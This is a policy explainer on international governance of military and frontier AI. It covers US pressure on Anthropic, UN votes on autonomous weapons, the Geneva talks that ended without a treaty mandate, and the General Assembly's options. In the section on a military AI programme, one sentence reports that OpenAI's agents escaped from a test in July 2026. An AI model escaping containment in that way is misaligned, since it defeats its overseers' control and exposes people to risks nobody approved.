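- **Priority orders.** Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company accept defence orders and fill them first. Wilful refusal is a crime.
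- **Demands for information.** President Biden used the same law in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order in 2025.
- **Seizure.** Another statute lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain defence orders. Without such authority he cannot, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 after President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War.

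Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on how it applies to an AI model. The act fits best when a company already makes the product and the government wants its orders filled first. Using it to remove contract terms would be a stretch, and using it to make engineers retrain a model would be a bigger one. In 2016 the FBI tried, under a different law, to make Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that this would be compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so it remains unsettled whether forcing a company to write software is compelled speech.

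A government can also more easily force a company to supply an existing model than to develop the next one. A copy of Claude on the Pentagon's servers keeps working without Anthropic's help, but competitors' models may overtake it within months. Developing better models requires the cooperation of researchers, who can resign. Penalties have not changed Anthropic's terms so far, though they may have influenced its rivals. A company deciding whether to refuse a clause now knows that it could spend years in court if it does. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

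Governments have much less power over foreign suppliers. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the press reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Israel could look for another supplier, but it had no equivalent of the Defense Production Act that could compel a company in Washington State. Most countries that buy American AI for their forces are in the same position.

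### China

Chinese law gives the state broader powers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian resources. Official policy also promotes "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between companies and the armed forces.

It is much harder to establish how often the state has to compel anyone. Chinese military procurement notices from 2025 mention DeepSeek's models, and American officials have accused the company of willingly helping the armed forces, though they have published little evidence. A notice that mentions a model does not prove that its developer took part, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Researchers linked to the Chinese military used Meta's Llama, for example, although its licence at the time prohibited military use.

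No leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused a military request. The companies may agree with the requests, object in private, or consider refusal pointless. They have reason to be careful. In November 2020 regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Trump and Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic is somewhat similar. But Anthropic sued its government, won in one court, and kept arguing its case in the press, which would be very hard for a Chinese company to do.

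### What this means for promises between states

A government that negotiates limits on AI has to make commitments on behalf of companies as well as itself. The US government would struggle to do this. It can threaten to ruin Anthropic over a contract clause, but it would need new legislation to create a licensing system that could make American developers train more slowly. Nor can it offer China the developers' voluntary safety pledges as its own commitments. Smaller countries are in an even weaker position, because they cannot promise anything about how an American company will train the models their own armies use.

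China's government can more easily give orders to its companies, so a Chinese promise might cover more of the industry. But outsiders would be less likely to learn that a company had broken it, since they would have no public lawsuits or leaked memos to read.

Even a government with full control may not want to promise much. The Pentagon refused to give its own supplier a written limit on uses it said it did not intend, so it seems unlikely to accept a stricter limit from a rival in talks on autonomous weapons. A treaty would at least place the same limit on the rival, which Anthropic could not do, and that might be enough to change the Pentagon's position. But the September ruling has made it easier for the Pentagon to insist on unrestricted models at home, so it has less reason to seek a treaty.

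The UN's texts on AI have left out military AI, but an agreement on civilian AI would still have to deal with it. Claude Gov and the Claude that office workers use come from the same developer and much the same research. A cap on training civilian models would therefore also hold back the models that armed forces plan to buy, and defence ministries would have good reason to oppose it. If the agreement exempted military projects instead, a government could protect a favoured developer by calling the developer's next training run a defence project.

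## What international rules exist for military AI?

No treaty deals specifically with AI in war. The general laws of war apply to it, and governments are discussing further rules in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which decides by vote, and under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 29 October 2026, the committee voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Three weeks later, in Geneva, the CCW parties agreed only to spend two more years working on a text that may not be legally binding.

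### What the laws of war require

Anyone who plans an attack must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions to reduce harm to civilians, and not go ahead if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military gain. These duties are the same for a rifle and for a drone that finds its own target. In 2019 the CCW parties also agreed on 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons, according to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026). One is that people stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer that responsibility to a machine.

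Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine in advance whether using it would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results, so other governments cannot tell how strict the reviews were.

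These rules do not settle how much a human must do. An operator might watch one drone and approve one shot, or send a hundred drones to attack any armoured vehicle they find in a valley over the next six hours. Both could be lawful, but in the second case the operator has to judge beforehand who will be in the valley. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, sees a very high risk that such weapons will misidentify targets, because they do not understand context as people do.

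The law also makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so if a weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody foresaw, there may be no guilty individual. The state would still be responsible, but it may be difficult to make it pay compensation.

The United States would largely let each state impose its own controls in line with existing law, and Britain has taken a similar view, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. A reasonable argument for this approach is that general rules cover weapons nobody has invented yet, whereas engineers might soon find a way around a definition written in 2027. But in 1995 the CCW parties banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. Some lawyers thought the general ban on unnecessary suffering already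 covered these weapons, but after the specific ban, manufacturers and soldiers knew exactly where the limit was.

### The votes in New York

The First Committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023, and since 2024 it has also voted on other military uses of AI. These are the committee votes, in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Date | Subject | Vote | Main request |
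|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | A report on governments' views |
| 5 November 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161–3–13 | Consultations open to all states |
| November 2024 | Military AI in general | 165–2–6 | A report on governments' views; voluntary help for poorer states |
| 6 November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | Completion of the elements of an instrument |
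| 6 November 2025 | Military AI in general | 166–5–5 or 163–5–5 | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva |
| 6 November 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | Human control of such systems |
| 29 October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | Negotiation of an instrument |

The requests on autonomous weapons have become stronger. In its 2025 draft, the UN General Assembly committee asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish their preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations". A year later it asked for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. This was a committee vote, although The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, an AFP report, describes it as a vote of the General Assembly. The plenary had not yet passed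 the text when the Geneva conference met.

The American position changed with the president. *Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) and a later Human Rights Watch report (2024) do not list the United States among the countries that opposed or abstained on autonomous weapons texts in the first two years. The United States also voted for the first text on military AI in general. Under President Trump, it has opposed texts on both subjects. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Arms Control Association) describes its opposition to those on military AI in general.

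Some of the doubters are smaller powers. When the full Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, the 15 abstainers included Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. All of them have reason to fear Russia, which opposed the resolution and would not have kept to it. By November 2026 Ukraine had said that it supported a new protocol, or was at least willing to consider one.

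The general resolution on military AI has a different purpose. The United Nations summary of the 2024 vote shows that the committee wanted views on areas other than autonomous weapons, such as the use of AI to plan operations or analyse intelligence. The Netherlands, which sponsors the resolution with South Korea, said a year later that it did not presume "a fixed endpoint", a United Nations transcript records. (The Arms Control Association gives 166 votes in favour in 2025 and Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* gives 163.)

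Mexico's text on nuclear command systems had much less support, and its eight opponents included Britain, France, Russia and the United States. Yet Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They seem unwilling to let states without nuclear weapons write that rule for them.

### What Brazil, Austria and five others proposed

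Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restrict particular weapons by adding protocols to it. Before the CCW's five-yearly review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons within a year. Bot Mutiny reports that a wider group of 50 states, led by Ireland and including France and Germany, wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and present a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting.

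Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) says the protocol should prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross would ban those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and those designed or used to attack people directly. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could fall outside both bans.

The negotiators would have had a text defining autonomous weapons to work from, which the CCW's expert group had agreed on 5 September, according to an AFP report carried by Citizen Digital, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Reaching that agreement may have weakened the text considerably. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026).

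In early October the United States proposed an alternative, a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* describes both timetables.

### The week in Geneva

The conference opened on 16 November and stalled at once. Russia would not accept the agenda unless observers spoke last, and no other state backed this demand. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was trying to stop the European Union, which attends as an observer, from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russia's objections, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Egypt has not joined the convention, and on the last day its delegation shouted at the conference president because several non-member states were kept out of the negotiations.

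At a meeting that ended on 21 November, delegates told the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years and to recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The seven states wanted one year and a binding text, while the United States wanted five years and a non-binding one. The conference chose two years and postponed deciding whether the text would be binding. Each side could accept this without giving up its main aim.

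It also resembles the result of the previous review conference in 2021, when the parties told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days in 2022 (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The new task is more definite, because "an instrument" means a single agreed text, while "possible measures" could have meant almost anything. But the experts are still asked to "consider", and they must still agree by consensus.

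### Who prevented a treaty mandate?

Published accounts agree on the outcome but differ on who was to blame. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) and Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relay this version. UNN's *The United States, Russia and Israel blocked restrictions on “killer robots”*, which draws on Euronews, blames all three countries. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, though advocacy groups complained mostly about Russian obstruction. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, writes that Russia, the United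 States, Israel and several others considered the demands premature and excessive.

Russia clearly did the most to waste the week, but its tactics do not explain the lack of a mandate. The United States had come with a plan for a non-binding text, and even without Russia there, both the United States and Israel would have had to reverse their policies. Under the consensus rule, any of the three could block the proposal alone, so the accounts that name all three explain the result better. The Guardian's account better describes how the delegations behaved, although it relies on diplomats whose governments had their own reasons to single out Russia.

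The Guardian also counts South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. This is difficult to reconcile with the 22 October call for a negotiating mandate, which France and Germany signed. They may have changed their minds, or a diplomat may have mistaken their fallback position for their preference. None of the six had voted against the October resolution. Governments' real positions are hard to establish when decisions require consensus, because a government that privately dislikes a treaty can let Russia or the United States reject it.

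China benefits from this as well. It says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. It abstained in New York, but three weeks later in Geneva it was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

Five states voted against the proposal in the General Assembly, accounting for 3% of the votes cast. All of them except North Korea are parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a single party's objection would have been enough to block it.

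### Progress or delay

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She admitted that Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that she also regretted the parties' failure to review how well states carry out the convention's existing rules, which was part of the purpose of the meeting.

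The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity and that states must still find a way to meet the request of the 163 governments, Anews reports. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, criticised the "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states were content to talk for a 14th year. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

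Nakamitsu is right that the parties had never before agreed to produce an instrument on this subject. The campaigners' objection is more that the same governments will be able to block the result in 2028. No account of the Geneva deal describes any consequences for Russia or the United States if they do.

Article 8 of the convention offers another route. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a state can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Around 100 countries supported binding rules in November, which looks like enough even if a few of them are not parties. The article does not settle whether such a conference could adopt a protocol by vote. The main opponents would presumably decline to join the protocol anyway. Some groups would prefer to go to the General Assembly, where a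 majority decides.

The harm from the delay depends partly on how far such weapons have already spread, and reports conflict on this. Experts told the news agency DPA in November that they had no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, but AFP wrote that Russia had reportedly used fully autonomous drones to deadly effect in Ukraine. The answer probably depends largely on what counts as "fully" autonomous, and it is hard to tell from wreckage whether a person approved the strike.

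### Which civilian texts leave out the armed forces

Rules on autonomous weapons would cover only a small part of military AI, and the main agreements and laws on AI in general mostly exclude the rest.

| Text | Legal force | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding law in the EU | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Binding on states that join | National defence; states may also exempt national security activities |
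| American-led and Chinese-led Assembly resolutions, 2024 | Recommendations | Everything outside the "non-military domain" |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Advice and discussion | Military AI |
| Russian-led Assembly draft, November 2026 | Recommendation, approved in committee only | Military applications |

The drafters had practical reasons for excluding military AI. EU governments largely control their own defence policy, and few states would let a civilian regulator into a classified laboratory. Several of these texts would probably not exist without the exclusions. These are fair reasons for each exclusion, but they hold only if someone else is dealing with military AI.

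The exclusions offer limited relief to companies that sell to both civilian and military buyers. The word "exclusively" in the EU's law means that a model on general sale stays covered even if an army also buys it. An excluded system also becomes covered if someone uses it for civilian purposes. The exclusions leave the largest gap for models that a state trains for its own use and never puts on the market.

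### A military programme for general-purpose AI

Suppose a defence ministry hires a developer to train a frontier model on government servers. The ministry plans to use it for planning, intelligence and hacking, but not to fire weapons. The civilian texts exclude the project because it is military. The Geneva talks do not cover it either, because they concern weapons that select and attack targets, and a general-purpose model is not such a weapon until somebody connects it to a weapon.

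The duty to review new weapons would apply only in part. Lawyers would probably count a hacking tool as a means of warfare, but not a system that summarises intelligence reports. The ministry would do its own review of the hacking tool, and the protocol does not require it to share the findings. The laws of war on targeting mainly govern attacks during an armed conflict, so they would barely apply to an agent that escaped from a test in peacetime, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

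An AI system that only recommends targets falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon if a person approves each target. Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to the Guardian's report in Antena 3, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Several officers can work at once, so this rate does not prove that anyone approved strikes carelessly. It does suggest why Pakistan, in the First Committee's debate in October, raised target identification as an urgent problem separate from the weapons that fire.

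Only the general resolution on military AI is broad enough to cover the imaginary ministry's programme. So far the Assembly has used it to ask for views, voluntary assistance and three days of talks.

### The UN or a summit

The United States told the First Committee that the UN is the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik. It has not applied this view consistently, since it took part in the UN-hosted CCW talks in Geneva and brought its own proposal. The United States may find the CCW more acceptable because other members cannot outvote it there.

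Governments that want rules have also met outside the UN, at summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, and about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported its non-binding "call to action". About as many states endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

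The next summit, due in Nairobi in April 2027, covers military AI as a whole, so delegates could discuss a military training programme there without first having to classify it as a weapon. But the two governments most likely to run such a programme did not sign at the last summit.

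## What could the General Assembly decide next?

The General Assembly's options on AI range from adopting the Russian draft, which a committee has already approved, to calling for a halt to frontier development. Most governments have not said how they would vote on the more ambitious options, so the probable opponents listed below are inferred from recorded votes and speeches.

| Option | Who could table it | Majority needed | Probable opponents | What would change the next day |
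|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the Russian-led draft | Russia and its co-sponsors; already with the plenary | Simple | The 57 that voted no in November, including the US and the EU | Disputed phrases become agreed UN language |
| Strengthen the Panel and the Dialogue | Costa Rica and Spain, or the Group of 77 | Simple; two thirds for the budget | The US, perhaps Paraguay | The UN could start hiring, if it had the money |
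| Special session on AGI | Any member | A request from 97 members, or an ordinary vote | The US | Preparations begin for a meeting |
| Advisory opinion | Any member | Simple, going by past practice | The US and perhaps others with large developers | The Court starts collecting arguments |
| Mandate for treaty talks | The African Group, or states from several regions | Simple, or two thirds on a security subject | The US; Russia too if the treaty covers weapons | Diplomats get a committee and a deadline |
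| Call for a moratorium | Any member | Probably two thirds | The US, Russia and probably China | Nothing in law |

### How close the November vote was

The Second Committee approved the Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. Only votes for and against count, so the draft had 58%, enough for a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would have required 91 of the 136 votes, so at least 12 opponents would have had to change sides.

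The sponsors could more easily reach a two-thirds majority by persuading 18 of the 57 opponents to abstain than by winning over abstainers. A vote of 79 to 39 is just over two thirds, whereas against 57 opponents they would need 114 votes, and so the support of 35 of the 42 or 47 governments that abstained. The sponsor of the next AI text could therefore gain a good deal by dropping whatever leads doubtful governments to vote against it, even if they would then abstain rather than support it.

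The draft is not certain to win a simple majority either. If 12 supporters switched to voting no, it would lose by 67 to 69. Opponents could also ask the plenary to treat the draft as an "important question", which requires a two-thirds majority. But that motion needs a simple majority to pass, and a group with enough votes to pass it could usually defeat the draft outright.

The February vote on the Panel's members was far more lopsided, with 117 for and 2 against. But one of the two opponents, the United States, has about 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, according to the Panel's figures. If all 117 supporters agreed to license frontier training, most of them would have no developers to license. They do have customers whom the developers want, so a majority that refused to buy unlicensed models would be hard to ignore. However, voting for a resolution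 does not commit a government to refusing those models.

### Finishing what is on the table

The plenary was due to take up the Russian draft in December, but no result had appeared by 4 December. The draft will probably pass, because votes seldom change much between committee and plenary. Opponents could still ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, such as the one about monopolies, to try to remove it.

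Adoption would not give the Panel or the Dialogue new money or powers. Russia would gain wording to quote in the 2027 negotiations, and developing countries would gain a formal statement that those negotiations should cover technology transfer.

A text that strengthened the Panel and the Dialogue could draw on the support they had in February. It might schedule Dialogue sessions after 2027, pay for poorer countries' delegates to attend, or add the working group on AGI that the Club of Rome's letter asked for. It could also give the Panel a standing instruction to report on serious incidents. The Panel showed it can do this with its September brief on the Hugging Face breach, which warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to Borenstein (2026) in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. None of these changes would let the Panel demand to see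 an unreleased model.

In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) suggests peer review, in which governments examine one another's conduct. Schoemaker, who heads work on digital technology at a United Nations University research centre, notes that such reviews have changed what states do without binding them. One example is the Universal Periodic Review, in which each UN member answers questions about its human rights record. An AI version would make a government explain in public how it supervises its AI developers. But these reviews depend on governments taking part, and the United States did not attend its own human rights review in November 2025.

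Money is the larger obstacle. Members owed the UN's regular budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of cash by July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). The Fifth Committee spent five weeks on the problem in March and then postponed it. It also tries to settle budgets by consensus, which gives the United States, the largest contributor, a chance to hold up funds for bodies it considers an overreach. A proposed Global Fund for AI would need $3 billion, nearly as much as the UN's regular budget for a year.

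Governments might hesitate for reasons beyond putting their own countries first in their budgets. The EU would probably support stronger bodies only if the text kept to the 2025 timetable, and the Group of 77 would want help with building capacity in return. Those demands are compatible, so strengthening the bodies is the most promising of the options that would change anything.

### A special session on AGI

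A request for a special session needs the support of 97 governments, a majority of all members, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. The 117 governments that were in favour in February would be enough, but the 79 that supported the Russian draft would not. The Assembly can also set a date for a special session itself by an ordinary vote.

The United States would presumably object, but it could not prevent the meeting. Other countries' lack of interest looks like the bigger problem, since the expert panel's 2025 proposal had made little progress a year later.

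Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Governments could already raise AGI there, but a special session might also attract heads of government.

Past sessions differ a lot in what they achieved. The 2001 session on HIV/AIDS produced a declaration with dated targets and support for a global fund that began work the next year. The December 2020 session on COVID-19 consisted of two days of speeches and briefings and ended without a negotiated text. Sponsors of an AGI session would need to agree on what they wanted from it before the leaders arrived. The main proposal so far is a list of four things to consider.

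### A question for the Court

The General Assembly could request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice without cooperation from the United States. Any member could draft the question. Australia has an obvious reason to do so after the Medicare breach, though it might hesitate to embarrass an ally. The Assembly's 1994 request for an opinion on nuclear weapons passed with less than two thirds of the vote (78 to 43, with 38 abstentions), so a divided Assembly can still send a question to the court.

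Climate change offers the best recent comparison. Students from Pacific islands began the campaign for an advisory opinion, and Vanuatu took it up with other small island states. Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) recounts that the Assembly adopted their request by consensus in 2023. The Court found that a state may break international law by failing to regulate the emissions of private companies. An equivalent finding about AI would imply that the United States has duties to other countries for what its developers' AI agents do.

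But the process is slow. Vanuatu's diplomacy lasted from 2019 to 2023, and the Court answered on 23 July 2025, according to ICLRC's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 80/263*. The answer came about 28 months after the request. If the Assembly sent a question about AI in December 2027 and the Court took as long, the answer would come in the spring of 2030. At the rate the Scientific Panel reported, AI agents would by then be able to complete tasks 16 to 128 times as long as they could when the Assembly sent its question.

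An advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) would not end the argument either. The Assembly endorsed the Court's climate opinion in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (Vernon Rive's *UN General Assembly endorses ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*). IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* reports that one delegate at the time called the Court's approach an overreach into state sovereignty. The United States could make almost the same objection about AI.

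The procedure would have some value before any ruling. Governments that take part have to put their legal views in writing, and nearly a hundred spoke at the climate hearings. China has not specified the limits it favours, and a request would put some pressure on it to say what it thinks the law already requires. The judges could also give a bad answer. If they found that states owe each other very little in this area, developers' home governments would cite the ruling for years.

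### Negotiating a treaty over objections

The Assembly has recently started treaty talks that rich countries did not want, through the same committee that handled the Russian draft. In November 2023 the Second Committee rejected a British amendment by 107 votes to 55, then voted 125 to 48, with 9 abstentions, for work towards a UN convention on tax. VATupdate's *UN Second Committee approves draft resolutions on international tax cooperation* (2023) gives both results. The 125 votes were 72% of those cast for or against, enough even under a two-thirds rule. The United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions* records that Nigeria introduced the next text for the African Group a year later, and that it also received 125 votes.

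The tax campaign began with a bloc that agreed on what it wanted. The Group of 77 says in its *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) that it represents two thirds of the world's nations. Its members include 133 of the UN's 193 member states, or 69%, and Palestine, a UN observer without a vote. If all 133 voted yes and every other state voted no, they would win by 133 to 60. The bloc supplied at most 76 votes on the Russian draft.

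A treaty on frontier AI would have to benefit its members. The obvious bargain would combine the safety testing that many European governments want with the funding and skills that developing countries want, and the two groups together could outvote any opponents. But the human cloning talks suggest that combining demands in this way is risky.

Autonomous weapons are a more likely subject for a first mandate. In October, a committee voted 163 to 5 for negotiations. That margin would meet even a two-thirds requirement, and the Assembly would not need consensus to start them. Another candidate is AI in nuclear command, where the full Assembly adopted a text demanding human control in late 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents included Britain, France, Russia and the United States, so negotiations on such a treaty would start without most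 of the states that have nuclear weapons.

The United States opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI, which asked for little more than three days of talks. According to the Arms Control Association, it warned of "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. A treaty would hardly be easier for it to accept. The United States also walked out of the UN tax talks in February 2025, and they continued without it. Those talks can still produce something useful because other countries can change how they tax American companies within their own borders. Countries that joined an AI treaty could likewise regulate the sale and use of American AI there, but not the training of AI in the United States.

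### Calling for a halt

A resolution could ask states to stop training models above some level until developers can show that the models are safe. No such resolution came to a vote in 2026, and the people best placed to call for one have sought weaker measures. According to Borenstein, Guterres told the Assembly in September that the world should advance the conditions for "responsible pacing", which falls well short of a halt. In a statement from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' calls for pacing but wanted practical solutions that match the urgency.

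Votes for a moratorium would be hard to find. The United States and Russia oppose slowing AI development, China rejected the developers' request for a slowdown, and many developing countries distrust limits. The 20 countries behind the leaders' call might support a conditional pause. A moratorium justified by danger to international security would also probably need a two-thirds majority.

Supporters could still gain from a resolution that the main states ignored. The Assembly first called for a moratorium on executions in 2007, by 104 votes to 54. Support had grown to 130 votes by 2024, and several countries abolished the death penalty in that time. China and the United States opposed the resolution throughout and kept executing people. It may have helped to isolate them, but it had not stopped them after 17 years, and people who want a moratorium on AI generally think they have much less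 time.

### The dates ahead

| Date | Event | What governments could settle |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Plenary considers the Second Committee's drafts | Whether the Russian text becomes a resolution |
| 1 January 2027 | The next Secretary-General's term begins | Who leads the UN's work on AI |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Shared priorities, in the first negotiated text to come out of the Dialogue |
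| From September 2027 | New Assembly session, with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact | Whether to change the UN's role in AI |
| November 2027 | A year since Guterres asked for a common framework on AI risk | Whether the framework exists |
| February 2029 | The first Panel members' terms end | Who replaces them |

The January date is in doubt. The Security Council must recommend a candidate for Secretary-General before the Assembly can appoint one, and it did not agree on one in its tenth straw poll on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes of encouragement, but two permanent members discouraged her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight, with one permanent member against. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* also reports that a senior UN official might act as caretaker. *What happens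 if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* (Massoud, 2026) explains that the Charter has no rule for this situation. In 1950, when a Soviet veto blocked the Council, the Assembly extended the sitting Secretary-General's term by three years.

The vacancy matters for AI because so much of the UN's work on it came from Guterres himself. He proposed the Panel's members and co-hosted the Bridgetown summit. He says he will urge his successor to make AI a priority. But a caretaker would have little standing to press governments for a framework by November, and the Security Council cannot choose anyone the United States vetoes.

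Schoemaker expects the important decision about the Compact's review to be its scope, which officials appointed by the Assembly's president will work out with governments, possibly before the new Secretary-General takes office. A narrow review would check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, while a wide one could also assess arrangements that states have built elsewhere, such as Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, against a common set of expectations. A narrow review seems more likely, because Washington and Beijing probably don't want their own projects assessed this way.

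### How soon could there be a treaty?

Most published judgments are pessimistic, and few include numbers. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report from November 2026, predicts that even Guterres's framework will be difficult while the United States and China compete for supremacy. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch said in September that a global agreement would take years. Both are opinions given without a probability or method.

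Three earlier negotiations allow only a rough estimate of how long talks on AI would take. The treaty banning nuclear weapons was finished less than seven months after the Assembly mandated talks. The cybercrime convention took five years from the first vote, and the tax convention is due about four years after its first vote. If the Assembly ordered talks on AI in December 2027, a text might be ready between the middle of 2028 and the end of 2032, and states would then still have to ratify it. The nuclear talks went fastest largely because the states with nuclear weapons stayed away. Talks that included the United States and China would probably finish towards the end of that range, if at all.
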